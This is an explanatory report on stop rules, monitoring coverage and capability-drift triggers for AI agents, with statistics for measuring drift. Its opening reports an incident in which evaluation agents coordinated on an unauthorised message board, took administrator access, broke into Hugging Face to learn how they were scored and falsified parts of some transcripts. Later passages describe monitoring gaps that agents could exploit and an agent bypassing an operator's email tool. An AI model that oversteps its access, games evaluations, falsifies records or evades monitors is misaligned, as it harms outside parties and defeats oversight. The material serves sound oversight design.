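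In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI's own report puts more weight on a search for the solutions themselves. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to get around the evaluation, which is one of the items that should stay fixed.

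The evaluation set was also faulty before anyone tampered with it. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

OpenAI had several signals before the attack:

| Date (2026) | Signal or event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 May | an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | no halt reported |
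| 27 June | a security tool flagged network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | an alert followed the crash of a shared software service; responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | took the service offline and revoked credentials; resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | agents reached the public internet again | none |
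| 11–13 July | agents broke into Hugging Face | none |
| 19 July | a security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | began stopping the runs the same day |
| 20 July | responders found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face attack | informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

The agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's production systems on the afternoon of 11 July. OpenAI's alert came just under eight days later, on 19 July. It concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it took until the next day to connect it to the activity at Hugging Face. Counting from the message-board sighting in late May, the delay was about 54 days.

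Hugging Face was faster, cutting off access on 13 July, two days after the agents entered its production systems, according to the company's timeline as relayed by Dubach. It announced the attack on 16 July. At that point it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The difference between these failures matters when designing a stop rule. On 27 June the tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but no rule made the alarm trigger a halt. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, though scanning may have seemed unremarkable in a test of hacking ability.

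Stopping that run would probably not have been enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs launched from 7 July, after OpenAI had shut down the compromised service, patched it and started again. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not appreciate the message board's significance at the time. A halt in June would have prevented the attack only if its reset condition had required someone to understand the agents' behaviour before the next run.

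OpenAI has since changed the default and now expects staff to pause the activity if its monitors page them about a severe violation and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule fails closed after a delay, but it still depends on people following it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it made the claim knowing exactly what the monitor should have found, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. A fair test would use incidents that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

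The incident also bears on how far an operator can trust the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records. The 7% is a rough figure, because Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

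### Activity the monitor never receives

A trigger cannot fire on what nobody observes. If $c$ is the share of activity that reaches the monitor, and $s$ is the share of violations that the monitor recognises when it sees them, then for violations spread evenly over all activity

$$P(\text{trigger fires} \mid \text{violation}) = c \times s.$$

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, make the same separation in their proposal for outside audits of AI developers. They would have a developer show that its monitors run wherever it uses agents internally, and separately that the monitors can detect an agent running without authorisation.

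The best public estimate of $c$ at a large developer comes from METR. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026. They had access to its code and documentation and interviewed about a dozen staff. METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*).

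*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the range covers traffic through the Responses API, the interface programs use to call OpenAI's models, and that METR attached substantial uncertainty to the range in both directions. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the eligible share was 99.2%.

If a monitor recognises 90% of the violations it examines, coverage of 75% to 94% would give an overall detection rate of about 68% to 85%. Eligibility can overstate coverage, because it means only that the monitoring system could have examined the traffic.

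OpenAI had earlier put the unmonitored share much lower, at under 0.1%, mostly in custom or local set-ups, according to IT Brief UK. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they may count different kinds of traffic at different times. But an operator who applied the 0.1% figure to all internal agents would have badly underestimated how much went unmonitored.

It is also hard to tell from an average where the gap is. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, while the Hugging Face attack came from research evaluations, so high coverage of Codex did not help detect it. The formula's assumption that violations are spread evenly is wrong here, and it is even less accurate if an agent can choose to act where nobody is watching.

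The exercise found that this was possible in principle. One flaw could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, and CNA also mentions two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators have not verified this, and that only a broad summary of their 61-page report is public.

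When a monitor's coverage is incomplete, a lack of integrity alarms may mean that the agent behaved well or that the monitor missed its violations. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack, METR (2026) warned that a sharp fall in observed misconduct in future models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

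Comparing the budget meter's call count with the monitor's gives an exact check on part of the monitor's coverage. The meter already counts every model call that passes through it, and the monitor can count every call it receives. If the maintenance agent's meter shows 412 calls and its monitor has received 405, seven calls went unobserved, and a stop policy that fails closed would halt the agent until someone finds them. The comparison misses any call that bypasses both counters, such as one the agent makes with another team's access key.

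## What counts as capability drift

The budget and integrity triggers can both miss a change in the agent's abilities, so the operator also needs a drift trigger. To design one, the operator must first define "drift", a word researchers use for at least four different changes.

### Four changes that share a name

Capability drift is a change in what the agent can do. Suppose a provider updates the model behind the maintenance agent, and the agent can now find the security hole in 45% of test programs, up from 15%. Nobody asks it to look for holes, so its daily work looks the same.

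Behavioural drift is a change in what the agent tends to do. The maintenance agent might stop running a project's tests before it submits a repair. It can still run them, and does whenever instructed, so its pass rate on the probe tasks stays at 40%. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures a similar tendency, how often agents overstep their permission to use data and tools. Each model attempted the tasks four times. On tasks where a model overstepped at least once, it did so in 83% to 86% of attempts on average, which looks more like a consistent tendency than chance. The paper uses "drift" to mean departing from a rule, whether or not anything has changed over time, so an agent that oversteps equally often every day shows authorisation drift but not behavioural drift.

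Goal drift is a change in what the agent aims at. The maintenance agent might come to aim at closing tickets when its instructions tell it to repair faults. As long as the company closes a ticket only after the repair works, both aims lead to the same actions, and no test of ability or behaviour would reveal the change. Researchers study goals through behaviour, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) defines goal drift as behaviour that diverges from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier evaluation of agents trading simulated stocks, found that the agents drifted more through inaction, such as failing to sell shares that didn't fit their goal, than through active choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could keep to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tried. According to *Inherited Goal Drift*, more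 recent agents resist pressure well but often drift when they take over the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. This may happen when an operator installs a better model and keeps the old one's work log.

The agent's surroundings can also change while the agent stays the same. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' skills, points out that a new data format or interface can break a skill nobody has changed. Suppose the web address of the registry where the maintenance agent downloads components changes. Real repairs start to fail, but the probe tasks use a frozen copy of the registry, so their pass rate stays at 40%.

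Many changes in an agent's environment are harmless, and a useful detector has to ignore them. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests for this with edits that look like breaking changes but break nothing the skill relies on. The test set also contains 174 breaking changes that a language model proposed and 107 that occurred in real software, including moved addresses, new versions and altered login methods.

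Each of these changes needs a different response. Retesting the whole agent is a slow way to find out that a web address has moved, and correcting the address doesn't help if the agent has learned to find security holes.

### A definition in steps

Take one type of task, such as fixing bugs. Let

$$p_i(A, H, T, b)$$

be the probability that agent $A$ passes a randomly chosen task of type $i$ when harness $H$ runs it with tools $T$ and budget $b$. The agent includes its current model, instructions, memory and skills. A pass rate means little without the other labels, since a larger budget alone can raise it.

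For $k$ types of task, the agent's capability profile is the list of these probabilities:

$$p = (p_1, p_2, \dots, p_k).$$

The operator records a baseline $p^0$ at approval and a new profile $p^t$ at a later time $t$. Capability drift has occurred if the distance between them exceeds a tolerance $\tau$:

$$D(p^t, p^0) > \tau.$$

The later test should use the agent's current harness, tools and budget, because a new tool may have caused the change. A second test with the old harness and tools can help find the cause. If the agent passes 55% of the tasks with the current set-up and 40% with the old one, the gain depends at least partly on the new harness or tools.

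Tests can only estimate the true probabilities $p_i$, so a working trigger must also allow for measurement error. The examples below treat every percentage as exact.

### Choices that change the verdict

The formula does not specify the tasks, the distance or the tolerance. Suppose the maintenance agent's 200 probe tasks fall into three types, and its results change as follows:

| Task type | Probe tasks | Passed at approval | Passed later | Change |
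|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 100 | 50 (50%) | 38 (38%) | −12 points |
| Updating components | 60 | 24 (40%) | 24 (40%) | 0 |
| Finding security holes | 40 | 6 (15%) | 18 (45%) | +30 points |
| All | 200 | 80 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 0 |

The agent has become three times as good at the skill an attacker would value most, but it has also become worse at fixing bugs, which leaves its overall pass rate unchanged. A trigger that monitors only the overall pass rate will therefore not fire.

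Using absolute changes stops them from cancelling out:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \,\lvert p_i^t - p_i^0 \rvert, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1.$$

The result now depends on the weights $w_i$. If the operator weights each type by its number of probe tasks, the distance is $0.5 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 30 = 12$ points, which exceeds a tolerance of 10. If the operator uses each type's share of the agent's daily work, say 69% bugs, 30% updates and 1% security, the distance is $0.69 \times 12 + 0.01 \times 30 \approx 8.6$ points, and the trigger does not fire. Weighting by workload is a sensible way to judge how useful the agent is but a poor way to judge danger, because an agent can do great harm with a skill it rarely uses.

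The choice of tasks matters even more, since a skill that no task tests has a weight of zero. Without the 40 security tasks, the pass rate on the other 160 falls from 46% to 39%. That is within a 10-point tolerance, so the operator would conclude that the agent had only become a little worse. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, list the same weakness in benchmarks generally, which can miss any drift outside the tasks they contain. The set should at least include whatever the operator relied on the agent being unable to do. It therefore needs some tasks that the agent failed when it was approved, which a developer trimming the set for efficiency might be tempted to drop.

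Many definitions count only losses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes "model and behavior drift" as a gradual degradation of alignment properties. If the maintenance agent's success at finding security holes rises from 15% to 45% and nothing else changes, a rule that counts only capability losses would not count this as drift. A rule that counts only gains would let the agent keep submitting repairs after its success at fixing bugs had fallen to 10%.

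Regulators also use one-sided comparisons. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice don't have to publish certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But a less capable agent isn't necessarily safer. If the maintenance agent gets worse at spotting security holes, it may miss one that its own patch introduces.

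A more practical rule sets separate tolerances for gains and losses in each type of task. Writing $\Delta_i = p_i^t - p_i^0$,

$$\text{drift} \iff \Delta_i > g_i \ \text{ or } \ \Delta_i < -l_i \ \text{ for at least one } i,$$

where $g_i$ is the largest gain the approval covers and $l_i$ the largest loss. The operator might allow a gain of 25 points and a loss of 10 in bug fixing, but a gain of only 5 in finding security holes. Both changes in the table would then fire the trigger. This rule needs no weights, and it tells the operator which skill changed. The drawback, as with any added trigger, is more false alarms.

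A trigger can also respond to the speed of a change instead of its size. Suppose success at fixing bugs rises by two points a week. A trigger with a 10-point tolerance fires in week six, when the total reaches 12, while a trigger that allows up to five points a week never fires. If success jumps by eight points in one week and then levels off, only the weekly trigger fires. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* uses both measures. Its controller tracks an index of how close the agent is to its limits and extends the recent trend in a straight line to predict when the agent will reach them. The prediction allows earlier action but becomes unreliable if the trend changes.

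The baseline for capability should change only when someone approves a new one. Suppose the operator instead compares each week's profile with the previous week's, with a tolerance of 10 points. An agent whose success at fixing bugs rises two points a week can then go from 50% to 90% in 20 weeks without triggering an alarm, because the operator in effect approves each small rise by moving the baseline.

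### Where drift comes from

The most obvious source of capability drift is the model's provider. An operator who uses a model over the internet may get a different version without changing anything. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* lists model updates, altered prompts and shifts in the inputs among the causes of drift that require no change to the agent's code.

Keeping the same model does not guarantee the same abilities. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had fallen. Three changes to the product around the model were responsible, and the model's weights stayed the same, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026):

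| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| a caching optimisation that contained a bug | 26 March | 10 April |
| an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic reports that it first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the faults. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described inconsistent symptoms. Before the first change, internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Performance could still have dropped sharply on a few tasks, though the published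 accounts don't establish that it did.

New tools can suddenly change an agent's capability profile. If the operator gives the maintenance agent a program that scans code for known weaknesses, the agent may find more security holes even though the model is no better at reading code.

Agents can also make tools for themselves. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that writes a small function to send emails directly, bypassing the email tool its operator controls. The agent has then changed its own capabilities in a way its designers didn't anticipate. This requires an unrestricted ability to run code, which they say most agents now used in companies don't have. The maintenance agent, which writes its own skills, comes closer to having it.

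Stored memory can have a similar effect without any new code. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before paying for a flight. One that looks suspicious is harmless, but a routine-looking one contains an attacker's payment address and makes the agent leak the customer's credentials while reporting a successful booking. Memory can also make an agent more capable, since a good note on how to fix one kind of bug helps it fix later bugs of that kind.

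An agent may also lose information during a long job. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness often compacts a long history by replacing old messages with a summary. Hafez and colleagues cite research in which compaction dropped constraints the agent was supposed to follow, and they note that every component can report success while this happens. In the third hour of a repair, an agent may lose the details of how the project's build system works and still pass every ten-minute probe task, so some probe tasks must be long enough to trigger compaction.

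An agent's own output can also make it drift further. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, suggests that one needlessly long answer in the agent's history makes more long answers likely. This is plausible, but Rath did not test it on real agents.

The harness can track several of these sources exactly by logging the model's version, the list of tools, and a hash of the instructions and each skill. A change in any of these, even an authorised one, is a good reason to retest. The operator could run the probe tasks after every new model version or tool and after every 20 new skills. Regular tests are still necessary because a provider may change something without changing the version name.

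### What the published measures measure

Measuring capability drift requires giving the agent comparable tasks at two different times and counting its successes. Most published measures instead compare patterns of behaviour, which are much easier to collect while the agent is working.

Rath's Agent Stability Index combines 12 components in four groups:

| Group and weight | Components |
|---|---|
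| Response consistency (0.30) | similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use (0.25) | choice, order and settings of tool calls |
| Coordination between agents (0.25) | rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; keeping to assigned roles |
| Behavioural boundaries (0.20) | length of output; new kinds of error; how often people intervene |

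Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. With a bar for the average of the three components in a group, the index is

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}.$$

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and the alarm sounds when the index falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

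Because the index is an average, it can hide a severe change in one area. If all three tool-use components fall to 0 and everything else stays perfect, the index is exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so there is no alarm. Another weakness is that the baseline is whatever the agent did first, even if nobody approved it. An agent that fails the same way every day gets a nearly perfect score, while one that learns a better method looks less stable.

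The index excludes task success, which Rath reports separately as 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about deployed agents. The human intervention rate is both a component of the index and one of the outcomes that supposedly worsen when the index falls, so part of that link follows from how the index is defined. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* nevertheless uses Rath's simulated results, together with a study of live agents, to support its claim that an unmanaged agent crosses a limit within hundreds of operations.

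MI9, a system for controlling agents while they run, uses a more careful baseline. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, keep a separate baseline $B_g$ for each goal $g$, because an agent that is writing a report should behave differently from one that is repairing a database. They compare the recent mix of events and tool calls, $P$, with this baseline using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

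$$\text{JSD}(P, B_g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x B_g(x)\log_2\frac{B_g(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + B_g).$$

The divergence is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose 50% of the maintenance agent's tool calls normally read files, 30% edit them and 20% run tests, and the shares are now 50%, 45% and 5%. The divergence is then about 0.046. Whether that should count as drift depends on how much the mix normally varies, and MI9 adjusts its thresholds accordingly. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

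If the agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour fits that goal. This avoids many false alarms, but the measures used here all describe behaviour rather than capability. An agent that runs a quarter as many tests may have become careless, or good enough to need fewer. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of risks in 1,033 scenarios, but a language model wrote the scenarios, and the figure covers all six parts of the system, only one of which is drift detection.

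El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, compare a run with correct ways of doing the task. Since a task can have many correct solutions, they use a set of reference runs. Let $x_i$ be the agent's step $i$ and $g_i^{(j)}$ the same step in reference run $j$. Drift occurs at step $d$ if some reference matches the run before $d$,

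$$\exists j: \; x_i \equiv g_i^{(j)} \;\; \text{for all } i < d,$$

and every reference fails to match it somewhere from $d$ onwards,

$$\forall j' \;\; \exists i \ge d: \; x_i \not\equiv g_i^{(j')}.$$

Taken literally, these conditions hold at the first step of any failed run, so the onset should be the last step up to which the run still matches a reference. The definition is useful for finding where a run went wrong, but it doesn't separate straying from inability, because a run that fails for lack of skill also stops matching every reference. By this definition, the maintenance agent drifted on 120 of the 200 probe tasks on the day it was approved. The method also needs a separate detector to supply a suspected onset.

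Pan and colleagues come closest to measuring capability. To find out whether a stored memory causes drift, they replay the rest of a run from the same point, once with the memory as it is and once after a language model has removed its suspicious content. The comparison gives four yes-or-no results. Action drift is a change in the agent's next action, such as a different tool or a different target. Outcome drift covers the other three:

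$$y_{\text{att}} = [\text{attack succeeds with the memory, fails without it}],$$
$$y_{\text{vio}} = [\text{violation with the memory, none without it}],$$
$$y_{\text{task}} = [\text{task fails with the memory, succeeds without it}],$$

where "without it" means without the suspicious content. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. Replaying runs is too slow for an agent at work, so they trained a smaller model to predict the four results before the agent acts. In the hardest of their test sets, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of memories caused drift. At a setting that flagged 10% of the harmless memories, the smaller model caught 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories that would mean roughly 23 correct flags and 96 false ones.

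The third outcome, $y_{\text{task}}$, does measure success on a task, but it isolates the effect of one memory at one moment and doesn't compare the agent with the approved version. It also counts only harm. If a memory lets the agent succeed at something it used to fail, removing the memory turns success into failure, and $y_{\text{task}}$ stays at 0. For example, a note that teaches the maintenance agent to find security holes would leave $y_{\text{task}}$ at 0.

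Hafez and colleagues avoid baselines of healthy behaviour and measure how strongly each message shapes the next one. If $S$ is the message the model receives, $A$ its response and $S'$ the message it receives next, their measure is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{I(A; S' \mid S)}{H(S' \mid S)},$$

the share of the remaining uncertainty about $S'$ that the response removes. A fall might reveal that the harness is losing information between steps. They state plainly that the measure doesn't establish task success, and they haven't tested it as an alarm.

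### Halting without a detector

Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, argues that a safe system needs no drift detector at all. Before every action, the system works out from current facts whether the agent still has the authority to perform it:

$$\text{outcome} = \begin{cases} \text{execute} & \text{if the facts are available and permit the action} \\ \text{deny} & \text{if the facts are available and forbid it} \\ \text{halt} & \text{if the system cannot establish the facts.} \end{cases}$$

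One example is a bank transfer that depends on the status of the account, the transaction limit and a risk indicator. The system accepts an uncertainty of up to 0.2 in each. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1 and all three facts are in order, the transfer goes ahead. If the amount exceeds the limit, the system denies it. If the risk indicator's uncertainty rises to 0.35, the system halts and looks for better information. On this view, drift appears as a failure to re-establish authority. Fernandez's sample code still calls a drift detector before and after each action, but he credits the detector with reducing unnecessary halts, not with making the system safe.

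The argument works for changes that affect the listed facts. An approval the agent got on Monday can't carry over to Friday if the account's status has changed in between. But the maintenance agent could triple its success at finding security holes while its permissions, repositories and budget all stay in order, and the system would keep executing its actions.

An operator can close this gap by adding one more fact to the list, that a test within the past seven days found the agent's capability profile within tolerance. The system would then fail closed, because a missed test would halt the agent just as a failed one would. Someone still has to run the probe tasks and decide how far to trust the result.

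## Measuring whether an agent's capabilities have changed

The maintenance agent's score on its probe tasks varies from round to round even if the agent stays the same. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the agent may try different fixes on different runs. A slow server may also push a repair past its time limit. A drift trigger has to distinguish this noise from a real change, which can take many tasks.

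### Why an unchanged agent gets different scores

A score depends on the agent's luck within each task and on which tasks the operator happened to choose. Let $q_j$ be the agent's chance of passing task $j$. If the operator draws $n$ tasks at random and runs each one $k$ times, the variance of the pass rate is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of $q_j$ between tasks and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average of $q_j(1-q_j)$, which measures luck within a task.

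Suppose the maintenance agent always passes 60 of its 200 tasks, always fails 100, and passes the other 40 half the time. Its average pass rate is 40%, with between-task variance $\sigma_B^2 = 0.19$ and within-task variance $\sigma_W^2 = 0.05$. If each run draws 200 new tasks of this kind, the standard deviation of the score is the same as before, about seven passes or 3.5 percentage points. Reusing the same tasks removes the $\sigma_B^2$ term and reduces the standard deviation to about three passes, or 1.6 points.

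Running each task several times reduces the second term further. METR runs each model about eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Eight runs per task would reduce the maintenance agent's 1.6 points to about 0.6, but each round of tests would cost $400, and the operator would learn nothing more about tasks outside the set.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. An outage that makes 30 tasks fail at once breaks this assumption, so the harness should log such errors separately and rerun the affected tasks.

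METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of existing models in January, the estimates changed although the models had not. Most of the change came from new tasks and random noise during runs, and a smaller part came from new evaluation infrastructure.

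### How many tasks a comparison needs

By a common convention, a test may raise a false alarm for 5% of unchanged agents (its significance level) and must detect a real change of a stated size 80% of the time (its power). Suppose the true pass rate rises from $p_0 = 0.40$ to $p_1 = 0.50$, and the operator draws fresh tasks for each measurement. With $\bar p = 0.45$ as the average of the two rates, each measurement needs

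$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.704 + 0.84 \times 0.700)^2}{0.01} \approx 390$$

tasks. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The first square root describes the noise if nothing has changed, and the second the noise if the rate has really risen.

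If the operator knew the baseline exactly, only the later measurement would be noisy:

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx 190.$$

An operator can estimate an agent's baseline closely by testing it on several thousand tasks at approval. This large test is needed only once, and it lets every later test use about half as many tasks.

| True change in pass rate | Tasks per measurement | Tasks if the baseline is known exactly |
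|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | about 100 | about 50 |
| 40% to 50% | about 390 | about 190 |
| 40% to 45% | about 1,530 | about 760 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. With 200 fresh tasks in each measurement, the operator can reliably detect a change of about 14 percentage points but will often miss smaller ones.

The same calculation shows which tolerances an operator can enforce for a single skill. Detecting a rise from 15% to 45% in finding security holes takes 36 tasks per measurement, so the agent's 40 security tasks are enough. But a tolerance of five points, which the operator might reasonably want for a dangerous skill, requires telling 20% from 15%. That takes about 900 tasks per measurement, or $225 at 25 cents each.

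### What pairing saves

The operator can do much better by giving the agent the same tasks both times and comparing the results task by task. McNemar's test, the standard method, ignores every task whose result stayed the same. If $b$ tasks changed from fail to pass and $c$ from pass to fail, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

In an unchanged agent, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, since luck works equally in both directions.

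Suppose the agent passed 80 of 200 tasks at approval and now passes 96 of the same tasks, having gained 24 and lost 8. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time, so the operator couldn't conclude much. Because the tasks are the same, the operator can compare the results task by task, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 24 to 8 only 0.7% of the time.

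For a true change of $d$, the number of tasks depends on the share $\psi$ whose results differ between the two rounds:

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

To detect a rise of ten points, the operator needs about 155 tasks if 20% of results differ and about 235 if 30% do. If half differ, the operator needs 390 again and pairing gives no reduction, because two unrelated sets of results would also differ on half the tasks. An operator can estimate the noise in $\psi$ by testing the agent twice on the day of approval.

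METR (2026) puts the error bars on a model's time horizon at roughly a factor of two in each direction, but says they are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models because the models' results are correlated.

Measurement errors can also cancel out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's estimates of how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those estimates could shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it changed the estimated doubling time of horizons by no more than 10%. A drift trigger benefits from the same effect because it needs only the difference between two measurements.

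### The same model in two harnesses

Pairing removes differences between tasks, but not between set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026, its organisers published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

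With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI's own products do. The model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks before acting, also mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
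| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. With effort set to "high" in both harnesses, the gap between the scores widens from 37 points to 45. More effort doesn't always help. In the Standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little.

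Readers can easily mistake a gap like this for progress. News coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the 7.8% came from a different harness, Standard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch story made this comparison without a caveat. On the harness both models used, the gain was still very large, but it was 55 points rather than 92.

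OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains part of the effect. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra also show a large gain from these features.

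### The same model with two budgets

Liu gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 64 tasks at low and at high reasoning effort, under five limits on output tokens:

| Output limit (tokens) | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 54.7% | 75.0% |
| 2,048 | 96.9% | 81.3% |
| 4,096 | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| 8,192 | 98.4% | 100% |

The better effort setting depends on the token budget. High effort leads at 1,024 tokens, low effort leads at 2,048, and above that there is almost no difference. The evidence is stronger at 2,048, where 11 tasks succeeded only at low effort and one only at high effort. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 0.6% of the time. At 1,024, 23 tasks succeeded only at high effort and 10 only at low effort. Chance would produce that 3.5% of the time, which isn't strong evidence from one of five comparisons.

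At high effort, every finished answer was correct, and with limits up to 4,096 tokens the only failures were answers that hit the limit. A harness that records why each attempt ended can therefore distinguish failures caused by a tight budget from those caused by a lack of skill. If the maintenance agent's pass rate falls after the operator lowers its token limit, and all the new failures are cut-off repairs, the operator knows to raise the limit.

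Pairing would have helped little in this experiment. At 1,024 tokens, 33 of the 64 tasks had different results at the two settings, slightly more than the 30 or 31 expected if the results had been unrelated. Chance seems to have largely determined which answers fit within such a tight limit.

### The same run with three scoring rules

METR's method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, the curve can be written as

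$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. At $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon.

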